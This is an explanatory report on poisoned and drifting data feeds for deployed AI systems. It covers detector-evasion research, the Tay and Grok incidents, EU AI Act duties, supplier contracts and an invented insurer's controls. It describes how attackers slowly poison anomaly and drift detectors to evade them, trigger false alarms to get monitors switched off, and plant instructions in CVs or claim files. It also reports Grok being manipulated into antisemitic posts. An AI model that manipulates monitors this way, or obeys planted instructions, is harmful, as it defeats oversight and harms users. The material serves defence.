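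The attacker wants to flood one route with traffic without setting off the alarm. In the weeks before, the attacker adds varying amounts of extra traffic to that route so that the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal. The first additions are small and mostly go unflagged. They make the next week's detector a little more tolerant, which lets the attacker add more. Leaving flagged traffic out of the training data doesn't prevent this, because the harm comes from traffic the detector failed to flag.

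An earlier abstract by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, reported how well this works. The detector missed 4% of floods after training on clean data, and 24% after a single week in which the attacker increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%. With the gradual method, increases of 5% a week over three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection. Growth of 5% a week could easily be mistaken for a normal rise in traffic.

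The 2009 tests of the gradual method used stable, simulated traffic, which should have made the detector's job easier. The researchers also had six months of real traffic, but it changed so much that the detector didn't work consistently from one week to the next. They explained that a system learning from changing data can't tell benign drift from poisoning.

Their defence replaces the usual measure of spread with the median absolute deviation, the middle value of the distances from the median. Extreme values barely affect it. For the numbers 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. Changing the 12 to 40 raises the standard deviation to 13.7 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1. With this measure and a matching alarm threshold, poisoning had little effect on the detector's model of normal traffic. But a median protects only while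 most of the data is clean, so a patient attacker who contaminates most of the training period could still shift it.

### Choosing what to compare with

A monitor's choice of baseline can also hide a slow change. Suppose a model's inputs move by 0.1 standard deviations a day, and an alarm sounds if today's average differs from the baseline by more than 0.5 standard deviations. Each average covers enough readings that chance variation is negligible.

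| Day | Difference from the day before | Difference from the previous seven days' average | Difference from a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.6 (alarm) |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 3.0 (alarm) |

If the alarm compares each day only with the day before, it never sounds, even though the inputs have moved by 3 standard deviations after 30 days. Comparing each day with a seven-day average also fails, because the average never falls more than 0.4 standard deviations behind the data. Updating the baseline only with data that passed the check doesn't help either, since every day's data passes.

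A fixed baseline catches the change on day 6. It also limits how far an attacker who knows the threshold can shift the data, but a shift within that limit may still be enough to do harm. If one standard deviation of the temperature is 4°C, a shift of 0.4 standard deviations is 1.6°C, which would raise a reading of 28.5°C to 30.1°C and trigger the weather insurer's payout.

The fixed baseline will also trigger an alarm every summer, because it detects that readings have changed but not why. The insurer could use a separate baseline for each month and compare the station with its neighbours, since a change of season affects readings at all the stations and a tampered sensor affects only one. Comparing stations is probably more useful for judging the cause than the speed of the change, though a replacement sensor would also affect only one station.

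### Attacking the drift detector itself

More recent research suggests that attackers can also reveal themselves by overdoing an attack. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested attacks on a malware classifier used together with a drift detector. The classifier labels each new file as harmless or malicious. The drift detector ranks the files by how much they differ from the training data, and people inspect the 500 that differ most. In one test month with 6,212 files, that would be about 8%. Malware gets through only if the classifier labels it harmless and it is not among those 500.

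The simulated attacker added a pattern to harmless files, which then entered the training data with correct labels. The attacker later added the same pattern to malware. Unlike the gradual Boiling Frog attack, this poisoning happened in one retraining.

Planting more files usually makes an attack on a classifier stronger, but it sometimes made the attack less successful when a drift detector called CADE ran alongside the classifier. CADE reduces each file to a few numbers and must be able to reconstruct the file from them. When there were many planted files, the region around the harmless files became too crowded, so CADE learned to place files with the attacker's pattern further away, where it ranked them as strange.

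This gives the agencies' rule some support, since a heavier attack was easier to notice, but the result depends on the detector. A file that CADE ranks as strange can rank as normal under Transcendent, the study's other detector, which measures distance from the line between harmless and malicious files.

Attackers could also take advantage of people's limited time. In a month with a lot of natural drift, unusual but harmless files would probably take up more of the 500 places, so more malware could go unchecked.

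### Tay and Grok

User posts can change a system's behaviour much faster than gradual poisoning. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot imitating a young American, on Twitter. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours, Tay was repeating racist messages and then producing its own, as eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported.

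Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed Tay's behavior on a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and said the company had failed to prepare for it. PCWorld noted that he didn't explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that asking Tay to "repeat after me" made it repeat a phrase and add it to its vocabulary. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which could mean only that they got it to repeat what they said.

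Tay fits the agencies' rule, because the change was abrupt and Microsoft blamed attackers. But the public version was less than a day old, so a monitor would have had almost no earlier behavior to compare against.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and published antisemitic messages. In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. According to xAI, the update was active for 16 hours and contained outdated code that made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones.

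In the rest of its explanation, reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI identified three lines in Grok's instructions, including one to reflect the tone and context of a post. xAI said these lines led Grok to give more weight to following earlier posts in a conversation than to responding responsibly. Musk had already given a simpler account, calling Grok "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to "be manipulated", according to PolitiFact.

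These accounts are compatible, since a mistake inside the company could have made it much easier for users to manipulate Grok. Monitoring the posts would probably have missed the problem, because X had extremist posts before the update too. Checking Grok's replies would have been much more likely to catch it.

### Learning from posts or only reading them

A system that only reads posts can recover as soon as the deployer removes them from the prompt or corrects the instructions, but one that has learned from them will keep the bad behaviour even when its inputs are clean. xAI's statement describes a system that read posts. Microsoft's public statements don't make clear whether Tay had learned from posts or only read them.

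A deployer with saved copies can find out by swapping the inputs and the system.

| | Last week's inputs | Today's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's system | Good answers | Bad answers mean the inputs are enough to cause the problem |
| Today's system | Bad answers mean the system has changed | Bad answers, which started the investigation |

The system here means the model plus its code, instructions and stored memory. If both test results are bad, the system and the inputs have both changed. If both are good, the problem occurs only when the new system receives the new inputs. By xAI's account, the test would have pointed to the system in Grok's case, as long as last week's inputs included some extremist posts. The next step is to restore one part of the system at a time. xAI ran similar experiments to find the three lines in Grok's instructions.

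The test shows where the change is, but not whether anyone intended it. Bad answers from today's inputs could come from a poisoned page or a typing error.

One failure can also lead to another, because people write about the first and models later read what they wrote. A week after the episode, xAI instructed Grok 4, a newer model, not to trust outside sources on the web or X about its identity. Willison explained that the change addressed Grok giving its surname as Hitler.

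### Automatic cut-off or human review?

If finding the cause takes hours, a deployer has to decide what to do in the meantime. An automatic cut-off can act within seconds of an alarm. A human reviewer is more likely to understand the cause, but may be asleep or busy, or may be misled by a coincidence, as Cloudflare's staff were.

Whether to pause automatically or have a person look first depends on how much harm a pause would do compared with bad data. Suppose the weather insurer would lose €50,000 from an hour of payments based on bad data, while an hour's pause would cost €500 in complaints and staff time. Pausing is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1% chance (500/50,000) of being correct. Even the earlier filter's alarms, which were correct only 4.5% of the time, would justify a pause. If a pause cost €25,000, the chance would have to exceed 50%, and a person should normally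 look first. A hospital system that warns nurses about patients in danger could easily be in the second situation.

A narrower stop is less disruptive. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported that Grok's public account was frozen on the evening of 8 July, while people could still use the chatbot privately. The freeze stopped the most visible harm, but private users may still have received bad answers.

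Automatic stops also give attackers a new target. Rubinstein and colleagues planned to study poisoning that makes a detector raise more false alarms. An attacker could use false alarms to shut down a system, or cause so many that staff get tired of them and turn the detector off. A company could plant suspicious text in the comments on a rival's website so that an assistant's filter blocks the whole site.

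What the system does after a stop can give someone a reason to trigger it. Cloudflare now keeps the old file if it can't read a new one. If there is no usable old file, it lets traffic through without bot detection. That is better than taking every customer offline, but a bot operator who could cause this failure would benefit from it. Similarly, somebody could trigger a stop in the insurer's system just after a high reading so that it keeps using that value.

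Switching to another station or holding payments avoids this. The insurer could also require a second sign of trouble before a costly stop, such as disagreement with nearby stations. If several stops happen in a week, a person should review them and ask who gained.

Automatic responses need testing too. Cloudflare (2026) described another outage, on 20 February, which began when the company tried to automate how it handled customers' routine requests to remove their internet addresses from a service. Staff had handled these requests by hand, and automating them was part of the company's work to make outages less likely.

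For most feeds, software should be able to make temporary changes on its own, such as pausing a source or holding a payment. A person should approve anything that is hard to reverse, including deleting documents and retraining the model. Each pause or hold also needs a named reviewer and a deadline.

### The same first response, but different repairs

The deployer can take the first steps without knowing the cause. It should stop the suspect data from triggering actions or entering training, switch to a fallback, and save the data and the system's state for investigation. Cloudflare reduced the harm at 13:05, half an hour before staff were confident that the file had caused it.

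An older version isn't always a safer fallback. In the spring of 2020, when few people were flying, an airline that went back to its last good forecast would have ordered meals for full planes. Ordering by hand would have worked better until the model caught up.

The later response does depend on the cause.

| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| The world has changed | Retrain on newer data once enough right answers are available |
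| The source has changed its units or format | Convert the data and keep the model |
| The deployer's own update is faulty | Undo the update and add a test that would have caught it |
| Somebody has poisoned the data | Close the way in, remove the planted data, and restore a model from before it arrived |

If the cause is unclear, the deployer should postpone retraining. An outdated model will usually lose some accuracy over a few more weeks, but a model trained on planted data may have to be replaced. If the deployer restores an old version, it should choose one from before the inputs first moved away from the fixed baseline. In the 30-day example, yesterday's model could have learned from 29 days of shifted data.

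## Who is responsible: law, standards, licences and contracts

A deployer can pause a bad feed on its own, but it often needs the data supplier's help to find the cause. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to rank job applicants. The system reads each CV, checks qualifications against a feed from a commercial register, and searches the web for information about past employers. The register then renames a field, and every nurse in its records appears unqualified. The employer, the register and the company that built the system could each have prevented this, and people disagree about which of them should have been required to.

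### The deployer, the AI company or the data supplier?

The best argument for making the deployer responsible is that it knows what the data is for. A blank field does no harm in a mailing list, but here it keeps a nurse from getting an interview, and the register's operator has no way of knowing that. The employer can also stop using the rankings as soon as they look wrong.

The company that provides the model or the search service has more control than the employer over what the system reads. In live search, the provider chooses and ranks the pages, while the employer may see only an answer and a few links. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that search results fetched while a system is running directly influence its behaviour, and that a company using an outside service over the internet typically can't see that service's logs. When a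 search company fixes a fault, it also protects all its customers, who would otherwise each have to find the fault themselves.

The data supplier usually knows about a change before anyone else. The register could have warned its customers about the renamed field with one email, while each customer would need to build a monitor to discover it. But a supplier can't warn customers it doesn't know about, and a website's owner may not know that an AI system reads the site.

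*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides duties according to principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. In the nurses' case, these don't all point to the same company, because the register controls the field, the employer is best placed to foresee the harm, and all three companies benefit. It therefore makes sense to divide the duty, as the EU's AI Act does, although the Act's division leaves gaps for live data.

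### Which systems the AI Act covers, and when

The Act's main rules on data apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group covers systems for listed uses, including employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services. The second covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The employer's ranking system is in the first group. An airline's baggage assistant probably isn't in either, so its operator would have to rely on other laws and its own contracts.

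The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones nearly all of Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include every article discussed below.

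The delay was partly because the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards. The European Commission calls such standards voluntary but "decisive for legal certainty", because companies can use them to work out what to do and authorities can use them to decide what to check.

The Act divides the work between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer that uses it.

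| Rule | Who must comply | What it covers | Does it reach a live feed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Provider | Training, validation and testing data | Only if somebody trains or tests the system on data from the feed |
| Article 15(4) | Provider | Errors and faults in the system or its surroundings | Probably |
| Article 15(5) | Provider | Attacks, including manipulated training data and inputs | Partly |
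| Article 26(4) | Deployer | Input data under the deployer's control | Yes, but the meaning of "control" is unclear |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | The system's operation | Indirectly, through its results |

### Article 10 on training data

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider's data practices must cover where the data came from, how it was prepared, what is missing and whether it could lead to discrimination. If a system involves no training, these rules apply only to its testing data.

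The article doesn't mention the data a system reads once it is in use. The Commission's summary on the same page, which isn't legally binding, misleadingly extends the requirements to "all datasets used in high-risk AI systems". Going by the article, the register's daily records don't have to meet these standards just because the system reads them. Documents in a RAG store are probably outside the article too, since the model retrieves them without learning from them.

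This changes if the provider retrains the ranking model on last year's register records, because those records are then training data. A provider that plans to do this should collect evidence of the data's origin and quality from the first day of the feed, because that evidence may be impossible to reconstruct a year later.

### Article 15 on errors and attacks

The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires the provider to make the system "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. A renamed field would be one such inconsistency. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that technical work on robustness often deals with shifts in input data, such as the different images a hospital gets from a new X-ray machine. On that view, the provider should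 have prepared the system for changes in how a source collects or formats its data.

If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must also eliminate feedback loops, in which the system learns from the results of its own outputs, or reduce them as far as possible. Suppose the employer's system ranks graduates of one college highly, the employer hires more of them, and the system learns from those hires. The next version will rank the college higher still, even if its graduates are no better than others.

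Article 15 describes data poisoning as manipulating the training data, which is narrower than the meaning used in most security research. This description does not cover a false page planted for live search to find, although the page might count under another item on the article's list of attacks, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A hidden instruction in a CV fits that item easily. A false claim on a website is a harder case because a model that repeats the page accurately has arguably made no mistake.

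The list isn't exhaustive, and providers have a broader duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs "by exploiting system vulnerabilities". Lawyers could argue about whether Germain's hot-dog page exploited a vulnerability or used search as intended. A provider would be wise to plan for such pages either way, since the harm to a user is the same.

### Article 26 on the deployer

The European Commission's *Article 26* comes closest to a rule about data feeds. It requires deployers to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative "to the extent the deployer exercises control" over it. The Act's definition of input data, quoted in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, covers data provided to a system or directly acquired by it, so CVs, register entries and search results should qualify.

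The meaning of "control" is less clear. On a narrow reading, the employer has no control over the register's entries, and no duty to check them, because it can't edit them. On a wider reading, it has a good deal of control, because it chose the register and can switch it off. The narrow reading would reward careless deployers, since a company that let its system search the whole web could deny having any control, while one that kept a careful allowlist would have taken on a duty. An employer with a signed contract for a feed shouldn't count on a court accepting the narrow reading.

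Even on the wider reading, the paragraph is less strict than Article 10 because it doesn't require input data to be accurate or complete. A register with an entry for every nurse in the country could be relevant and representative even if half its expiry dates were wrong.

The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, whether or not it controls the data. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend the system. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The employer might therefore have to act on a sudden fall in the number of nurses it shortlists, even if nobody had yet traced the fall to the register.

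Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. That is a short time for a hiring system, because if an applicant complains after nine months, the employer may already have deleted the record of what the register sent.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties without developing anything. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to comply with Articles 10 and 15 as well as 26.

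The chatbot's original provider must normally help the employer, and the 2026 amendments specify that this includes technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. But the original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The employer could then have all the duties of a provider but no right to the information it needs to carry them out, so it should read the chatbot's terms before connecting any feeds.

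### What suppliers owe

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A live data feed probably counts as a service, although data itself isn't on the list.

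Schnurr finds this hard to apply when a system calls a search engine or website only while it is running. The provider may not know in advance which sites the system will use, and the sites may not know that they are supplying a high-risk system. He recommends limiting the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning that system. Companies further up the supply chain would pass information along through their existing contracts.

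A chain of agreements through a shared platform needs far fewer agreements than having each provider deal with every supplier directly. Suppose 50 providers build high-risk hiring systems on the same AI platform, which uses four models and six data services. If each provider made an agreement with the platform and with all ten suppliers, there would be 550 agreements. With a chain, there would be 60, of which 50 would be between the providers and the platform and ten between the platform and its suppliers.

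But information takes longer to travel along a chain, and any company in the chain can fail to pass it on. If each handover takes two working days, news of a change takes six working days to go from a licensing body to the register, then to the platform, then to the provider. Article 25 also contains little about suppliers' duties to one another, so each company has to write the duty to pass on changes into its own contracts.

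Schnurr's proposal would also leave no supplier with a duty for a page that live search finds by itself, so the provider alone would carry that risk. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared, although they are not responsible for what he wrote. Large technology companies often supply parts of other companies' systems, so a narrow duty for suppliers would suit them. But the practical difficulty is real, since nobody can sign an agreement with every site on the web.

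### Licences, terms of use and the right to refuse

A supplier that makes its tools, services or components public under a free and open-source licence does not need the written agreement, unless it supplies a general-purpose AI model. A deployer that uses an open-source program to read weather reports therefore gets no promise of help under the Act and has to do its own testing of the program.

This exemption doesn't necessarily cover free services because, as Schnurr points out, many web services are free to access but not available under an open-source licence. The operator of a free search service could therefore be required to have an agreement with the provider, even if neither has considered it.

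Source owners have good reasons to want a right to refuse. They may have built a site for human readers and never agreed to support a hiring system or a medical device. Answering questions from AI companies takes time, and the answers could reveal trade secrets. A small publisher might reasonably prefer banning such uses to hiring someone to deal with them.

AI companies can reply that they need both the data and information about it. The law holds them responsible for the finished system, and they can't meet that responsibility if a supplier sells them data but won't explain it. If many sources refuse, systems will also have to use older or poorer data, which will leave their users worse off. Schnurr takes seriously the related worry that unclear or excessive duties could make suppliers withdraw from high-risk areas such as medicine, where AI may be especially valuable.

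As a compromise, he proposes letting suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms of use. But such a ban wouldn't release the register from its duties if it advertised its feed to recruiters, or knew about the employer's system and accepted it. This seems fair to both sides, but it is a recommendation, and Article 25's rule on suppliers contains no such opt-out.

### Feeds that contain personal data

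Almost everything in the employer's system is about identifiable people, so the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, also applies. The AI Act refers to the GDPR in several places. When a provider trains a system on personal data, Article 10 requires its data practices to cover the original purpose of collection. When the GDPR requires a data-protection impact assessment, which examines the risks to the people concerned, Article 26 requires the deployer to use the provider's information in that assessment.

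An external feed makes the assessment harder because the deployer didn't collect the data. The register may have collected nurses' details so that hospitals could confirm their licences, rather than to rank applicants. The employer should ask why the data was collected before it connects the feed.

Logs need the same care. They must be kept for at least six months unless data-protection law provides otherwise. A log of each register entry's identifier and hash would often be enough to investigate a mistake, without a second copy of everybody's details. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case reported after the July amendments that the proposed changes were still under negotiation, so deployers should plan around the current law.

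### Banks and other financial institutions

Supervisors already examine how financial institutions run their business. To avoid two sets of rules, Article 26 treats a financial institution as meeting its duty to monitor a high-risk system if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The institution must also keep the system's logs with the documents it holds under that law.

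This exception covers monitoring, but the same article has no similar exception for input data. A bank that uses an outside feed in a high-risk system would still have to ensure that the data under its control was relevant and representative. It could sensibly put the feed through its existing supplier approval process, as long as someone in that process checks the data as well as the supplier's finances.

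### Standards that organisations may choose to follow

Standards could clarify what the law leaves vague, but several of the main ones are unfinished. NIST, the US standards agency, is preparing "overlays" for its large catalogue of security controls. Each overlay selects the controls that matter most for a particular kind of AI system and explains how to apply them. NIST says organisations don't have to use the overlays.

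The outline for predictive AI includes a hiring system much like the employer's. It scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed, and learns from later interviews and hires. Besides the fail-safe measures described earlier, NIST proposes checking inputs, restricting them to trusted sources and approved formats, and recording their provenance. It also proposes tagging personal data with its permitted purposes and using less of it in training and testing. These controls closely match the vetting, filtering and use controls that other guidance recommends.

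The outline gives little detail on how to implement most of these controls. It also assumes an organisation already has NIST's moderate set of security controls, which many small companies won't have.

NIST planned to publish the first drafts for comment by the third quarter of its 2026 financial year (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was updated on 20 October 2026 and still listed only a concept paper and the outline. The title follows an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Earlier documents keep the old name, COSAiS, so finding all the guidance may require searching for both names.

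NIST's other project applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published in December 2025, has three parts, on securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The first is the most relevant to a deployer with external feeds. NIST planned a fuller draft for 2026 and held working sessions in April and May, but the status on the project's renamed page, *Cyber SI Profile*, is still reviewing comments.

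A voluntary standard can still matter in a dispute. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) predicts that the draft profile could become a benchmark that regulators and people suing a company use to judge whether it took enough care. Even if it does not, a deployer would be in a better position after a poisoned feed caused serious harm if it could show that it had compared its controls with a published list and recorded why it left some out.

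The European standards organisation ETSI has finished *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European Standard. ETSI's announcement, *A world first* (2026), describes the standard as addressing risks that include data poisoning and setting minimum requirements for everybody in the supply chain across the whole life of an AI system. This makes it useful in contracts, because a deployer and its suppliers can refer to the same text.

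Following ETSI's standard doesn't by itself show that a company complies with the AI Act. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the Act's high-risk rules, and a security baseline wouldn't cover everything those rules address, such as whether data represents the people a system will be used to assess.

### What a contract for a feed should cover

A good contract can close many of the gaps in the Act, including for systems that aren't high-risk. Article 25 allows but doesn't require the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the largest AI models, to publish voluntary model contract terms. The table shows what the employer might agree with the register. The time limits are examples and would have to fit the feed.

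| Term | What the register might promise |
|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice before it changes a field, a unit or its method of collection |
| Corrections | A warning within four hours of finding an error, and corrected records within two days |
| Provenance and quality | The origin of each record, the checks applied and any known gaps |
| Permitted uses | Separate answers for reading, storing and retraining, and for high-risk uses |
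| Audit and logs | Logs of what it sent, with access for the employer during an investigation |
| Incidents | A warning about serious problems that other customers have found |
| Liability | Payment for losses that follow from a broken promise, up to a stated amount |

Schnurr distinguishes between information that the supplier must send without being asked and information that it provides on request. The supplier has to send notice of a change without being asked, because the employer won't know to ask about a renamed field. The contract should name an address for these notices that somebody reads every day. If the register buys its data from licensing bodies, it should also promise to get the same notice from them.

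A correction notice needs to identify the affected records. Suppose the system ranks 400 applicants a day and the register takes two days to repair the field. If the employer is told only that the problem is fixed, it can't tell which of the 800 rankings were wrong. With a list of the affected nurses, it could rerun those cases and contact anyone it had rejected.

Information on request is better suited to investigations. Without a limit on requests, though, a supplier with 500 customers could spend three hours a year on each, or 1,500 hours in total, which is most of a full-time job. Schnurr suggests publishing general information once, clearly labelled with the product version it describes, and sharing test results privately under a confidentiality agreement. A trusted outsider could inspect the most sensitive material, such as security weaknesses, and report to the customer. He also proposes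 letting customers request more information about inputs that have a greater effect on a system's risks.

The term on permitted uses should also cover what happens when the contract ends. A deployer can't easily remove records from a model it has trained on them, so a contract that permits retraining should specify whether the deployer may keep using that model.

Liability terms will seldom cover the full cost of a serious failure. Suppose a weather feed costs an insurer €500 a month and the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees, or €6,000. If one false reading leads to €1 million in payments, the insurer recovers 0.6% of its loss. It could ask for a higher limit, but a small supplier couldn't afford to pay €1 million whatever the contract required. The €50,000 limit on unconfirmed payments suggested earlier would reduce the loss itself, and €6,000 would then cover 12%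 of it.

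## A policy worked out for one organisation

Larkfield is an invented insurer, and all its figures are illustrative. It sells home insurance and one-day rain cover for outdoor events. The rain cover pays €2,000 if more than 25 mm of rain falls in an hour, and a pricing model uses a weather agency's hourly readings to set its price. A claims assistant built on a language model uses live search to help staff with questions such as what a slate roof costs to repair. An AI agent reads invoices from repair firms and proposes payments.

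### The source register

Larkfield keeps a register of every outside source its systems may read, with one row for each source that passes vetting. The software that fetches data checks the register first, so it can't use a source whose approval has expired until somebody renews the approval.

| Source | Who can write to it | Who could profit from a false item | Approved use | Owner | Approval ends | If it fails |
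|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather agency's hourly rainfall | Agency staff, and anyone who can reach a gauge | Holders of rain cover, people who bet on the weather | Pricing; payouts only if a second provider agrees | Head of pricing | 31 March 2027 | Use the last good reading until it is two hours old, then stop quoting |
| Web results from a search company | Anyone | Repair firms, sellers, claimants | Background reading for staff | Claims manager | 31 December 2026 | Tell staff that search is down |
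| Invoices from 140 repair firms | Each firm's staff, and anyone who takes over its email | The firm, or a fraudster posing as it | Proposing payments for existing orders | Finance director | 30 June 2027 | Staff enter invoices by hand |

The column on profit is easy to leave out because the profit may come from something unrelated to the insurer. The Straits Times reported that the two Paris temperature contracts under suspicion attracted about $1.4 million in bets. An insurer that used the airport's readings would have received the same suspect figures, even with no part in the betting.

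### Who can write to it, and what could a mistake do?

The register shows how easily somebody could put a false item into each source. Larkfield then considers what that item could cause. The table combines the two, and the controls get stricter towards the bottom right.

| | Staff read it as background | It changes a price or a claim decision | It moves money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One supplier under contract** | Show the source and date | Automatic checks, a log and refunds for mistakes (*rain feed, for pricing*) | A second provider must agree (*rain feed, for payouts*) |
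| **Many known suppliers** | Show the source and date | Automatic checks, and staff review a sample | Match it with Larkfield's own records, and a person approves (*payment agent*) |
| **Anyone** | Filter it and show the link (*claims assistant*) | Two independent sources, and a person decides | Not allowed |

The same web page can therefore be acceptable for one use and banned for another. Suppose a roofer's website lists a price per square metre and a bank account, and 1 such page in 1,000 is false. A claims handler who reads a false page as background might waste €20 of her time before other quotes show that the price is wrong, which is an average cost of 2 cents a page. If the agent paid an €8,000 bill into the account on the page, the average cost would be €8 a page, 400 times as much. That average would soon rise, because fraudsters would have a reason to make more false pages once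 they knew that Larkfield paid on them.

The ban also has to cover indirect routes. The claims assistant can save notes in a claim file, and the payment agent reads that file to find the order for the work. Without further controls, the roofer's bank details could pass from the website to a note and then to the payment. So each note taken from the web keeps a label showing its source, and the payment software ignores labelled notes when it fills in an amount or an account.

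### Controls for the three systems

The pricing model relies most on monitoring and reversibility. Few people can write to the feed, nobody has time to check each reading, and Larkfield can refund a customer who paid too much. It logs which reading went into each price so it can find those customers.

Payouts are much harder to take back, so they need a second provider. In the Paris case, no neighbouring station recorded a similar jump, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), so comparing stations would have caught it. Critics complained that Polymarket's contracts still depended on a single data provider after it changed stations. The complaint is fair, because a fault in one agency's software can affect all its stations at once. Larkfield therefore requires two providers rather than two stations, and its second provider runs its own gauges.

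The claims assistant's main protection is that it can do little beyond searching, answering staff and saving labelled notes. But it does read claim files, so a planted instruction could make it put a claimant's details into a search. Ordinary software removes names, addresses and policy numbers from each search, and the assistant can open only the pages the search returned. FINOS's *Data Filtering From External Knowledge Bases* recommends similar masking. Despite its title, that control mostly covers leaks of confidential material from a firm's own wikis and document stores, so it helps little with false data from outside.

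The assistant can still repeat a false claim to staff. For questions about what a policy covers, it answers only from Larkfield's own documents.

The payment agent needs the strictest limits. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, discussed such agents with US state insurance regulators in August 2026. He said that approval should depend on the action, since looking something up is different from issuing a payment. Citing research by the UK's AI Security Institute, he also said that the number of servers that let agents make payments had grown from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. His remarks are in the minutes in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC).

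Larkfield's agent can only propose a payment. Ordinary software takes the account number from Larkfield's supplier records, never from the invoice, and rejects any invoice without a matching order. If a supplier asks to change its account, somebody calls the phone number already on file. After these checks, a clerk approves or refuses the payment.

A clerk who approves everything adds no protection. Under NAIC's later draft guidance, described in Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), regulators would consider whether a reviewer has suitable experience and the authority to reverse a decision, and whether measures such as override rates can show that the review process is effective. A low override rate is hard to interpret, though, because the agent may be making few mistakes. Larkfield therefore adds 20 false invoices to the queue each quarter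 and blocks payment on them. If the clerk approves more than two, her manager checks whether she has too many invoices to read or too little information on the screen.

### Rules that can fail a test

Larkfield writes all its main rules so that they can be tested. For example, it can test a two-hour limit on rainfall data by sending the model a reading that is 121 minutes old and checking whether the software rejects it. The rule "Rainfall data must be recent" would be useless because nobody could show that a system had broken it. The rules for web pages apply only when a page might influence a claim.

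| Rule | Rain feed | Web pages | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum age | 2 hours since measurement | 12 months for repair prices; undated pages don't count | 90 days since the work |
| Permitted range | 0 to 60 mm in an hour | Half to twice Larkfield's usual cost for the job | Within 5% of the order |
| Independent sources | One for a price, two for a payout | Two | The invoice, and a handler's confirmation that the work is done |
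| Who approves an exception | Head of pricing | Claims manager | Finance director |
| When an exception ends | After 24 hours | When the claim closes | After one payment |

Real events will sometimes break these rules. If 64 mm of rain falls in an hour and the second provider confirms the storm, the head of pricing can raise the upper limit to 100 mm for 24 hours. She records the reason and the new limit, and the software restores the old limit automatically when the time is up. Nobody can approve their own request, and a second extension needs a more senior person's signature. If one rule needs an exception every month, Larkfield should change the rule, or staff will learn to treat exceptions as routine.

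### Setting the numbers

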